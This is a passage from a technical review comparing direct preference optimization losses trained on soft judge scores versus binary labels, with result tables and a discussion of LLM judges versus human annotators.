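The penalty on $|h|$ holds the gap at exactly zero whenever the range around $q$ includes 0.5. This happens for scores from 0.35 to 0.65 with $\rho=0.1$, and from 0.26 to 0.74 with $\rho=0.3$. On those pairs, the loss is lowest when the model keeps the reference model's odds. A score of 0.7 with $\rho=0.1$ leads to a gap of 0.22, compared with 0.85 without the penalty.

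### The same pair under each loss

Each loss moves the model in a direction that raises the log-probability of answer 1 and lowers that of answer 2, multiplied by $\beta$ and a weight. A positive weight widens the gap and a negative one narrows it. The weights are

$$\text{DPO: } 1-\sigma(h),\qquad \text{conservative: } p-\sigma(h),\qquad \text{geometric: } (2p-1)\big(1-\sigma((2p-1)h)\big),$$

and DPO-PRO uses the conservative weight with $\hat p$ in place of $p$. The table gives them for a score of 0.7, with the same $\beta$ throughout. "Model's probability" is $\sigma(h)$, the preference for answer 1 that the model has learned so far.

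| Model's probability | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.15 | −0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.09 | −0.39 |

At 0.80, the model's preference probability is already higher than the judge's. DPO still raises it, because DPO's label is 1. Geometric DPO also raises it, about three quarters as strongly. Conservative DPO lowers it, half as strongly as DPO raises it, and DPO-PRO lowers it more strongly than conservative DPO does.

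As the last row shows, geometric DPO does not always give an uncertain pair less weight than binary DPO does. On this pair, it gives more weight once the model's probability passes about 0.87. The factor of 0.4 acts like a smaller $\beta$, which reduces the weight early in training but also makes it shrink more slowly.

### Win rates with PaLM 2 as the judge

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* introduced this comparison in 2024. PaLM 2-L's token probabilities gave a soft score for each pair of responses, and rounding that score gave the binary label. The experiment trained PaLM 2-XS, a much smaller model, using prompts from Reddit posts to summarise, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, and Plasma Plan, which asks for the steps to reach everyday goals such as seeing a film.

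The group built closely matched pairs by pairing existing good answers with answers from PaLM 2-L. They also made two variants of Plasma Plan. "Skewed" leaves out pairs with scores of 0.8 or more, and "Stairs" has more pairs at lower scores. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's answer to its own.

| Dataset | Before preference training | Binary DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
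|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.2 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Helpfulness | 62.6 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Harmlessness | 62.8 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Plasma Plan | 47.7 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 47.7 | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |
| Plasma Plan, Stairs | 47.7 | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 |

Geometric DPO beat binary DPO on all six datasets, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. Conservative DPO scored lower than binary DPO on five of them, including by 16 points on Skewed. Both methods received the same soft scores, so training on soft scores can work better or much worse than training on binary labels, depending on the loss.

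The gain for geometric DPO is small but fairly consistent. Plasma Plan has 861 test prompts, so a win rate near 84% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and none of the Plasma results would be convincing alone. The group reports that the improvements overall are significant at the 1% level. But they trained each model only once, and a significance test on those models' answers doesn't measure how much the results would change with a second training run.

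With Google's open Gemma models in place of PaLM 2-XS, geometric DPO also beat binary DPO on all three Plasma datasets, by 1.7 to 4.9 points, and conservative DPO again came last. A larger $\beta$ probably doesn't explain the gain. Geometric DPO used 0.3 on most datasets, against 0.1 for the other two losses, but the group tried several values on Plasma Plan and 0.1 worked best for binary DPO. On Reddit, all three used 0.5 and the gain was still 2.4 points.

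### The labeller was also the examiner

PaLM 2-L labelled the pairs, chose which saved version of each model to keep, wrote the answers the models were compared against, and judged the results. This was true for all the losses, so it doesn't by itself favour one of them. But soft scores pass on more of the judge's preferences than binary labels do, including any quirks, and a model that has learned those quirks will do well when the same judge grades it. PaLM 2-L agreed with human raters on 81.3% of 861 plan comparisons, and a gain of two points is small compared with the 19% on which they disagreed.

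Length is one possible quirk, because the judge's prompt asked for complete and informative plans. For two sample goals, the binary DPO model wrote plans of six and eight steps, the conservative DPO model three and six, and the geometric DPO model seven and eleven. Two samples are far too few to support a conclusion, but comparing plans of equal length would be a useful check.

The size of the gain also depends on how it is measured. In direct comparisons, PaLM 2-L preferred a geometric method's answers to those of its binary or conservative counterpart about 70% of the time. When the researchers compared each method's answers with PaLM 2-L's own and averaged the judge's probabilities rather than counting wins, geometric DPO scored only 0.8 to 1.5 points higher than binary DPO.

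### Why the target did worse than the weight

The group attributes conservative DPO's poor results to a mismatch between modelling preferences and writing text. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, they drew training data with two peaks, one in a region of low reward. Conservative DPO reproduced the preferences accurately, but its most likely action remained at the low-reward peak. Binary and geometric DPO moved probability to the region of high reward. The situation is similar for a language model that always writes its most likely next token, because an accurate probability for the second-best token does not improve the text.

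The classification results fit this explanation. On Plasma Plan, conservative DPO was on average the best of the three methods at predicting which of two answers the judge would prefer, but it wrote the worst plans. Binary DPO classified 94.0% of familiar pairs correctly but only 61.6% of pairs containing GPT-4's answers.

Part of conservative DPO's 16-point deficit may simply come from a poorly chosen $\beta$. Under conservative DPO, a score of 0.8 caps the reward gap at 1.39, and every score on Skewed was below 0.8. The starting model was weak and had a lot to gain from moving further. Lowering $\beta$ would allow this, since halving it squares the change in odds that a given reward gap implies. The group reports a search over $\beta$ for binary and geometric DPO but not for conservative DPO, which used binary DPO's setting. Without that search, it is unclear how much of the deficit is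 due to the loss function itself.

Results with another loss also suggest that a score works better as a weight. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logarithm with a squared error around a fixed gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

Conservative IPO moves the target to $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. Geometric IPO keeps the target and multiplies the squared error by $(2p-1)^2$. Against PaLM 2-L, geometric IPO improved on binary IPO for all six datasets, by 3.6 points on average, while conservative IPO improved on it for only two, with an average gain of 0.2 points across all six. The group also halved $\beta$ for geometric IPO, which raises the target, so its gains may not come entirely from the weighting.

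Conservative DPO did beat binary DPO in one test, in which the group trained a model on the helpfulness and harmlessness data together. Binary DPO won 71.6% and 70.3% of comparisons, conservative DPO won 72.7% and 72.4%, and geometric DPO won 74.1% and 73.7%. Helpfulness rewards detail and harmlessness often rewards a short refusal, so a loss that stops widening the margin between responses early may do less damage when the pairs conflict.

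### How much the pairs themselves matter

The group repeated the experiment with the original answer pairs, most of which scored either between 0.50 and 0.55 or above 0.95. Geometric DPO's lead over binary DPO shrank to between 1.4 and 1.8 points. This makes sense because geometric DPO ignores scores near 0.5 and treats scores near 1 like binary labels, so it can use the extra information in soft scores only when they fall in between.

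Changing the pairs had a larger effect than changing the loss. For harmlessness, binary DPO reached 66.5% with the original pairs and 75.4% with the new ones. For Reddit summaries, the new pairs did worse, at 16.9% compared with 22.9% for the original pairs. A developer with limited time may therefore gain more from choosing better pairs than from choosing between losses.

The soft scores did not make training noticeably more resistant to wrong labels. When the group reversed 30% of the Plasma Plan labels at random, binary DPO fell from 83.2% to 79.6% and geometric DPO from 85.5% to 81.1%. Geometric DPO stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 2.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

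### Soft targets from GPT-4's ratings

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* reported a more favourable result for soft scores, using a conservative loss. The researchers took GPT-4's ratings of answers, from 1 to 10, from the UltraFeedback dataset and set each pair's target to $\sigma(\gamma m)$, where $m$ is the difference between the two ratings. They tuned $\gamma$ on held-out pairs. For comparison, plain DPO used the same ratings only to identify the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 also graded the trained models' answers on MT-Bench from 1 to 10, and RewardBench measured how often each model gave the known better answer a higher implicit reward.

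| Model | MT-Bench, binary | MT-Bench, soft | RewardBench, binary | RewardBench, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 6.09 | 6.10 | 59.4 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 7.40 | 7.53 | 73.0 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.41 | 7.58 | 71.8 | 72.7 |

The MT-Bench gains are too small to be convincing. When the researchers removed the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with equal ratings and trained Gemma 7B with plain DPO on the rest, its score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. It is hard to see why removing pairs with no real winner would hurt so much, so the drop may mostly reflect chance variation between runs. If so, a gain of 0.13 could also be due to chance.

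The RewardBench gains are stronger evidence, because that benchmark doesn't rely on GPT-4 to judge the model's writing. They are gains in ranking answers, where conservative DPO also did well on Plasma Plan. Training separate reward models on soft targets instead of binary labels raised accuracy from 63.6% to 65.7% for Gemma 2B and from 73.3% to 74.6% for Gemma 7B. When these reward models were used to choose the best of many sampled answers, quality kept improving up to 256 samples with the soft-target models but peaked at 64 with the binary-label models. Soft targets therefore look more useful for training models to judge answers than to write them.

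When every pair had the same softened target, Gemma 7B scored 7.12 on MT-Bench, below plain DPO, whether the target was 0.9 or 0.8. Any benefit from soft targets must therefore come from the differences between pairs. Being able to tune $\gamma$ may also explain why this method avoided conservative DPO's losses on Plasma Plan, since a larger $\gamma$ moves the targets closer to 1 and lets the model move further from its starting point.

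Soft targets also delayed overfitting. By the third pass through the data, binary DPO's reward gaps on held-out pairs had risen sharply and its MT-Bench score had dropped. With soft targets, the gaps stayed moderate and the score was still improving. Soft targets may therefore be most useful when training for several passes.

### DPO-PRO under artificial noise

Kim and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, but their soft scores came from Eurus 7B, a reward model that gives each answer a number, and not from a prompted judge. They converted the numbers with the Bradley–Terry model and trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. To imitate unreliable labels, they mixed each score $q^*$ with its opposite:

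$$q_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,q^*+\alpha\,(1-q^*).$$

A score of 0.9 becomes 0.66 at a flip rate $\alpha$ of 0.3, which the paper calls low noise. At a flip rate of 0.6, the high-noise setting, it becomes 0.42. A flip rate above one half moves every score to the opposite side of 0.5, so the high-noise models were trained on mostly wrong preferences.

The table compares DPO-PRO with DPO and DrDPO, an earlier robust method that also guards against changes in the prompts and answers. The win rates, in per cent, come from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each model's answers with the dataset's preferred answers. The rewards are average scores from a reward model.

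| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 0.3 | Win rate, 0.6 | Reward, no flips | Reward, 0.3 | Reward, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 | 877 | 729 | 400 |
| DrDPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 | 898 | 754 | 419 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 | 924 | 713 | 447 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 913 | 695 | 500 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 | 781 | 656 | 499 |

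DPO-PRO had the highest win rates only at a flip rate of 0.6. With no flips or a flip rate of 0.3, all three versions won less often than DPO. With no flips, DPO-PRO compared better on reward than on win rate, but at 0.3 it again did worse than both alternatives.

The penalty on $|h|$ may explain this. At a flip rate of 0.6, all scores lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so with $\rho=0.1$ the loss for every pair is lowest when the model keeps the reference model's odds. The robust model does better here largely because it learns little from reversed labels. The rewards for $\rho=0.03$ and $\rho=0.1$ are almost identical, at 499.6 and 499.4, as one would expect if both models had stayed near their starting point. The starting model's score would confirm this, but the tables omit it.

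These experiments provide less evidence about the effect of rounding than the PaLM 2 experiment does. Kim and colleagues do not specify in their main text whether the DPO baseline received the soft scores or binary labels made from them. The comparison therefore tests the robust adjustment, but it may not test the value of keeping the probability.

### DPO-PRO on the maternal-health task

For the maternal-health programme, the soft scores were shares of ten GPT-4o-mini votes. Unlike chat data, this task had a correct reward function, written by people, for each instruction, so Kim and colleagues could measure how well each model's calls served the stated priority without asking a judge. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare the outcomes with those from the preferred functions in the dataset.

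| Method | True reward, no flips | True reward, 0.3 | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4 | 13.8 |
| DrDPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9 | 12.1 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 5,531 | 5,833 | 14.2 | 14.9 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7 | 14.4 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.3$ | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7 | 17.8 |

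Every version of DPO-PRO achieved a true reward 1 to 6% higher than DPO's, but DPO-PRO did not consistently have a higher win rate. Adding noise raised the true reward for every method, including by 4% for DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original votes were already unreliable and that the extra noise kept the models from fitting the errors in those votes.

The votes may have contained little useful information, because the fine-tuned model with the highest true reward used the setting that encouraged learning from them the least. In that setting, a flip rate of 0.3 moves all scores into the range from 0.3 to 0.7, and with $\rho=0.3$ the robust loss on all of those pairs is lowest when the model doesn't change at all, though noisy updates could still move it somewhat. Gemini 2.0, which had no fine-tuning and revised its own reward functions after simulating them, did better than all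 of the fine-tuned models, with a true reward of 6,073 and a win rate of 24.8%.

An earlier workshop paper by Kim and colleagues reports very different numbers for the same task with Llama 3 8B. Without flips, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With a flip rate of 0.3, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. It seems unlikely that flipping labels alone turned DPO-PRO's 20-point deficit into a 19-point lead, so the training or the evaluation probably varies a good deal from run to run.

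Other synthetic tests don't consistently favour soft labels either. *ADPO* (2025) compared soft and hard labels in 12 artificial scenarios with ten runs each, and hard labels did better in seven. Hard labels did better in two of the three scenarios with heavy noise, and soft labels did better in two of the three where the data changed between training and testing. The heavy-noise result goes against the common intuition that soft labels are safer when noise is severe. A hard label gives the model a decisive signal, and under heavy random noise the errors can average out over many pairs.

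### Weighting pairs by the judge's confidence

Later work has mostly used weighting. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains a small model on a modest number of labelled pairs, then uses it to choose a winner for each new pair. A stronger model trains on all the new pairs, with each pair's loss multiplied by a confidence computed from the difference between the small model's scores for the two responses. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) similarly weights human votes by how strongly the more reliable annotators agree.

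Multiplying the loss by a confidence $c$ gives a gradient weight of $c\,(1-\sigma(h))$. This is $c$ times DPO's weight throughout training, so unlike the weight in geometric DPO, it never exceeds DPO's on an uncertain pair.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) puts the weight inside the logarithm. It assumes that a label reports the true preference with probability $w$ and the opposite otherwise, which gives the loss

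$$-\log\big(w\,\sigma(h)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-h)\big).$$

Setting $w=1$ gives DPO, $w=0.5$ makes the pair uninformative, and any lower value reverses the label. With $w=0.7$ and a model that gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.80, the gradient weight is 0.10, about half of DPO's. The two losses differ more when the model strongly contradicts the label. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.02, DPO's gradient weight is 0.98 and this loss's is only 0.03, because under this loss the label is now more likely to be wrong than right. The smaller weight helps if the model is right but is harmful if the model is confidently wrong.

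A judge's soft score could serve as $w$, but the two mean different things. In this model, $w$ is the chance that a label is faithful to some true preference. If 70% of people prefer answer 1, the label may be perfectly faithful even though people disagree.

### What a miscalibrated score does

One advantage of rounding is that overconfidence has no effect on binary DPO, since a judge that gives 0.95 when the correct score is 0.70 still produces the correct binary label. Only errors that cross 0.5 change the label, and these have a large effect. The table shows the effect of different judge scores when the correct score is 0.70. It uses the weights at the start of training, when conservative and geometric DPO are identical, and the gap that minimizes each loss with a finite target.

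| Judge's score | Starting weight, binary DPO | Starting weight, conservative and geometric DPO | Final gap, conservative DPO | Final gap, DPO-PRO with $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.94 | 2.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.41 | 0 |

In conservative DPO, an error in the score shifts the gradient weight by the same amount at every stage of training. Overconfident scores push the model's gap between the two responses too wide, and underconfident scores leave it too narrow. If temperature scaling with one constant $T$ would correct the scores, tuning $\beta$ can have the same effect. For a single pair, raw scores with $\beta=0.28$ have the same optimal model as scores corrected with $T=2.8$ and $\beta=0.1$. A developer who tunes $\beta$ on held-out results may therefore correct uniform overconfidence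 without knowing it.

In geometric DPO, the error changes how much a pair counts relative to the others. Overconfidence on every pair does limited harm, because it makes the weights similar and moves the method back towards binary DPO. Uneven overconfidence is worse, because it gives some pairs too much weight relative to the rest. If a judge gives 0.95 to long answers that deserve 0.70 and is accurate elsewhere, the pairs with those answers start with more than twice their proper influence. Changing $\beta$ or applying a single temperature will not fix that.

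DPO-PRO protects least against overconfidence, the most common fault in judges, because it gives overconfident scores a smaller margin. For a score of 0.95, it considers only values from 0.88 to 1, all far above the correct value of 0.70. If a judge's scores cluster near 0 and 1, they must be corrected using labelled pairs before the robust loss is applied.

The last row of the table is the best case for soft scores. The judge has picked the wrong winner by a small margin, and rounding its score produces a full-strength push in the wrong direction. Conservative and geometric DPO begin with a fifth of that push, and DPO-PRO applies none. Soft scores help more when more of the judge's mistakes have scores near 0.5. When the judge is confidently wrong, all of these losses push in the wrong direction at almost full strength.

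A correction fitted on one set of pairs may also fail on harder ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used a judge's probability that an answer was correct as the reward in reinforcement learning. The judge was slightly underconfident over the whole training set, but on hard problems it gave an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. The paper recommends refitting on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. Answer pairs for preference training have no answer key, but the same check is possible with a hundred or so votes on the pairs the judge scores as closest.

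## Soft judge scores compared with binary human labels

A developer who replaces binary human votes with a judge's soft scores switches from people to a language model for labelling, and from labels that record only a choice to labels that record a degree of preference. If the trained model gets better or worse, either change could be the cause. Separating their effects requires comparing models trained on binary human labels, soft human labels, binary judge labels and soft judge labels.

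| Labeller | Binary label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| People | One person's vote | The share of several people's votes, or one person's graded answer, such as "slightly better" |
| Judge | The judge's verdict, or its score rounded to 0 or 1 | The judge's score |

Most experiments compare only two of the four combinations of labeller (human or judge) and label form (binary or soft). *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* compared binary and soft judge labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human votes with a judge's soft scores, which changes both the labeller and the form. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, tested what graded human labels add to binary votes, but used simulated annotators. I found no study that compares all four combinations.

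### One vote against one score

Suppose a share $p=0.7$ of people prefer answer 1. If a vote for answer 1 counts as 1 and a vote against it as 0, a randomly chosen person's vote equals 0.7 on average, but any single vote is off by 0.3 or 0.7. Its expected squared error is $p(1-p)=0.21$. A judge that gives the pair 0.85 has a squared error of $0.15^2=0.0225$. For a single pair, even a noticeably biased judge can therefore give a much more accurate estimate of the population share than one human vote.

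The judge's advantage shrinks when people mostly agree. At $p=0.95$, a single vote has an expected squared error of 0.0475, so the judge has to be within 0.22 of the true share to do better. Real judges often have larger errors. The best Gemma judge that Li and colleagues trained had a typical error of about 0.28 against the votes of simulated people.

Training also favours human votes because it combines information from many pairs. If a model learns one average preference from $M$ similar pairs, independent human errors average out, leaving a squared error of $0.21/M$. A judge that is 0.15 too high on every pair has a squared error of 0.0225 regardless of the number of pairs, so human votes are more accurate with ten or more pairs. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) when the true share is 0.70.

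| Source of labels | 1 pair | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from a representative group | 0.458 | 0.145 | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| The same, but one vote in five is a coin flip | 0.475 | 0.155 | 0.062 | 0.043 |
| Votes from a group in which only 60% prefer answer 1 | 0.500 | 0.184 | 0.111 | 0.101 |
| Judge, 0.15 too high on every pair | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
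| Judge, off by 0.15 in a random direction on each pair | 0.150 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Either judge, with scores rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Careless voting has a limited effect, because random votes pull the average towards 0.5 without changing which answer has the majority. An unrepresentative group is a more serious problem, because more votes don't reduce its error of 0.10. If the group were further from the target population than the judge is, more votes would never make its average as accurate as the judge's score.

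The last row shows that human votes and rounded judge scores behave differently, although both are binary. About seven in ten human votes go to answer 1, so training on many similar pairs moves the model's prediction towards 0.7. If a judge scores those pairs at 0.85, rounding turns every score into 1, and the data no longer reflects the 30% of human votes for the other answer. Evidence that a judge's soft scores work better than its rounded scores therefore does not show that the soft scores work better than human votes.

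How much of a judge's error is shared across pairs is an empirical matter, but the known biases are of the shared kind. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes the judge's reward as the true reward plus a fixed bias $\delta$, such as a taste for long or confident answers. In a comparison, only the difference between the two biases matters:

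$$P_{\text{judge}}(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(r_1-r_2+\delta_1-\delta_2\big).$$

Adding 0.89 to the log-odds raises a soft score from 0.70 to 0.85. If answer length causes this shift, it recurs across thousands of pairs, and a model trained on these scores learns to write longer answers.

### Human votes against judge scores in training

Lee and colleagues at Google trained PaLM 2 XS to summarise Reddit posts, give helpful answers and give harmless ones. They took response pairs and human labels from existing datasets, with 92,000 comparisons for summaries and more than 40,000 for each of the other two tasks. PaLM 2 L scored the same pairs using token probabilities averaged over both orders of the two responses. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the PaLM 2 L scores, then used each to provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

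Three human raters compared the results for each item. The table gives percentages. Win rates are against the model before reinforcement learning, and the last three rows show how often each reward model matched held-out human votes.

| Measure | Trained on human votes | Trained on judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate | 73 | 71 |
| Summaries, win rate adjusted for length | 61 | 59 |
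| Helpfulness, win rate | 64 | 63 |
| Helpfulness, win rate adjusted for length | 61 | 61 |
| Harmless answers | 76 | 88 |
| Reward model accuracy, summaries | 79.3 | 74.2 |
| Reward model accuracy, helpfulness | 76.0 | 67.8 |
| Reward model accuracy, harmlessness | 72.1 | 69.7 |

In direct comparisons, raters chose the judge-trained model 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness, neither significantly different from an even split. This is good evidence that judge scores can replace human votes on these tasks without a large loss. A small loss could have gone undetected, because all the comparisons in the paper together used about 2,000 rating items.

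The result is weak evidence about the effect of soft labels, because Lee and colleagues give no results for scores rounded to binary labels. They chose soft labels because these carry more information than binary ones. A gain from the soft labels could have offset a loss from the judge's bias, or neither effect may have been large.

The scores may not have been very soft either. For summaries and helpfulness, the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which usually pushes the verdict's probability close to 0 or 1. PaLM 2 L also favoured the same position in both orders for 18% of the summary pairs, so most of the averaged scores were probably near 0, 0.5 or 1. For harmlessness, the judge saw two worked examples and answered without reasoning. Its labels clearly beat human votes only on this task, but one task is not enough to show that the softer scores were the reason.

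A judge's agreement with human votes was a poor predictor of the trained model's quality. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for a larger judge, yet the model trained on its labels still won 68% of comparisons against its starting point. After adjustment for length, it won 59%, the same as with the larger judge. Swap averaging may have helped. PaLM 2 XS favoured the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs, and averaging moves the scores for such pairs towards 0.5, where they have little influence on training. In another test, higher agreement did seem to matter. Raters preferred summaries from a model trained on labels with 78.0% agreement to those from a model trained on labels with 76.1%, by 59% to 41%.

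Lee and colleagues also averaged the judge's probabilities over 16 reasoning texts sampled at temperature 1. This lowered agreement with the human verdicts from 78.0% to 72.8%. Averaging over four texts gave almost the same result, so agreement probably fell because the sampled reasoning was worse than the single most likely text. They rounded each score before comparing it with the human verdict, so the result doesn't show whether averaging brought the scores closer to the share of people who preferred each answer.

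### What graded human labels could add

Liu and colleagues varied the form of the label while keeping the labeller the same. They let a label take several values between 0 and 1 and assume that its average over annotators equals the true preference probability. Because the training loss is linear in the label, all labelling schemes that meet this assumption have the same expected loss and differ only in noise. They prove that graded labels never give a higher Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise, than binary ones. A lower value gives a tighter bound on errors on new data. The proof covers both reward models and DPO.

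To test this, they treated a strong reward model's scores as the truth, converted them into probabilities and drew labels at random from each scheme. They then trained two small reward models, with five runs per scheme. The third column of the table shows the variance of one label when the true probability is 0.7, and the last two columns show percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

| Permitted labels | Labels drawn at $p=0.7$ | Variance | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
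|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 in 70% of cases | 0.21 | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 in 60%, 1 in 40% | 0.06 | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.5 in 33%, 0.8 in 67% | 0.02 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| The probability itself | always 0.7 | 0 | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Allowing a tie produced at least two thirds of the total gain for both models. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the total gain was about half a point or less, which is within the variation between runs. The benefit therefore appeared mainly on pairs unlike those in the training dataset.

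The binary labels in this experiment were drawn at random, as human votes are, rather than rounded from scores, so this is the closest available test of one vote against the full share. But the labels were unbiased by construction, and real annotators' labels may not be. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population prefers the answer. If two answers differ only by a repeated closing sentence, everyone may call the cleaner one "slightly better", which gives a label of 0.75 when the true share is 1. Averaging across annotators would not remove this error because they all share it, whereas plain votes would have given the right answer every time.

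Extra ties also helped less than the table might suggest. With the number of pairs fixed, making a quarter of them ties raised RewardBench accuracy by 0.1 points for Llama and 1.7 for Gemma, but making half of them ties lowered it for both. The paper's claim that ties help is based more on held-out pairs from the training dataset.

Reward model accuracy does not reliably predict the quality of the final model. Lee and colleagues compared two prompts, and the one without reasoning text gave the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%), but raters preferred the resulting summaries only 41% of the time. A five-point gain on RewardBench may therefore not produce better writing.

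Developers do not always use the preference grades they collect. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team had annotators choose among four strengths of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the other two.

### Swapping and mixing labels on the same pairs

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained models on the same pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using either 50,000 original human labels or labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Four annotators then compared 250 pairs of answers. With identity preference optimization, the model trained on the probe's labels beat the one trained on the original labels. With DPO, it lost to the model trained on the original labels but clearly beat one trained on random labels. The sample is small and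 the probe is not a prompted judge, but the reversal suggests that the ranking of two label sources can depend on the training loss.

Adding judge labels to human votes does not necessarily help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both, the resulting model won 71% of comparisons against its starting point, versus 74% with human votes alone, but the difference was not significant. They suggest that using a much larger share of judge labels, or training on judge labels first and human votes later, might work better.

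Comparing binary and soft labels from both humans and judges would require a dataset with several human votes on each pair. Researchers could train one model on a single randomly drawn vote per pair, one on the share of all the votes, one on the judge's score and one on that score after rounding, then have new human raters compare the four models. For a fair comparison, the two models trained on human votes would need the same total number of votes, because the share needs several votes per pair. Asking raters how strongly they prefer one response costs little more than asking for a plain vote, so it is a cheaper way to get soft labels from people than collecting several votes per pair.

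### When a judge grades the result

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* used human raters for its main results. Many other experiments use a language model for the final comparison, sometimes the same model that supplied the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the same judging infrastructure serves both labeling and evaluation.

This makes the evaluation circular, because training and grading share the same bias. Suppose people find two models equally good, but one has learned the judge's bias toward length, which adds 0.89 to the log-odds that the judge prefers its answers. The judge will then prefer that model's answers 71% of the time. The problem is worse when comparing a model trained on judge labels with one trained on human labels, because only the first could learn the judge's biases from its labels. Grading with a different judge helps if its biases differ,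 but two judges that both reward length will make the same mistake. Lee and colleagues did not fully avoid this problem, because a language model helped them choose which saved version of each model to evaluate.

Length complicates human evaluation too. In the summary task, the judge-trained model's summaries averaged 164 characters, the vote-trained model's 161 and the starting model's 132. To adjust for length, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used its prediction for equal lengths. This lowered both trained models' win rates by 12 points, more than half of each model's lead over an even split. The adjustment may also remove real differences in quality, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. But the drop was the same for both models, so in this case judge labels did not encourage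 length noticeably more than human votes did.

Style is harder to adjust for. *TUR-DPO* (2026) compared a judge's preferences with those of two human raters on 200 items per task. The judge sometimes rewarded fluent but poorly supported claims that the raters penalised, particularly claims about little-known people and things. A model trained on such labels could learn to sound well informed without being so, and the same judge would give it higher scores for this.

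A common reply is that human labels are unreliable too. In the summary dataset, people agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of comparisons, and the judge agreed with them on 78.0%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues measured the judge only on pairs where the annotator had expressed high confidence, which are probably easier than average. More importantly, disagreement among people is mostly harmless to training if it is random, whereas a judge can agree with the majority on most pairs and still make the same mistake on all the rest. People's shared preference for length counts as an error only if the developer wants to improve on their choices rather than predict them.

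### Testing a judge against a few people

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that person comes closer to the remaining people's labels. The judge beats an annotator if its advantage is statistically significant after an allowance for the higher cost of human work. The judge passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators. On nine of the paper's ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed with at least one prompt.

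The test suits verdicts better than soft scores because it counts how often the judge comes closer and ignores by how much. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer 1 and a perfect judge gives it 0.90. With three annotators, all three usually vote for answer 1. The person left out then matches the other two exactly, while the judge misses by 0.10. Under the paper's rule for numerical labels, the perfect judge would lose 73% of comparisons. The developer can avoid this by rounding the scores before the test, and can check the soft scores separately by their average squared error. When predicting a person's vote, the perfect judge has an error of 0.09, compared with 0.18 for another person's vote.

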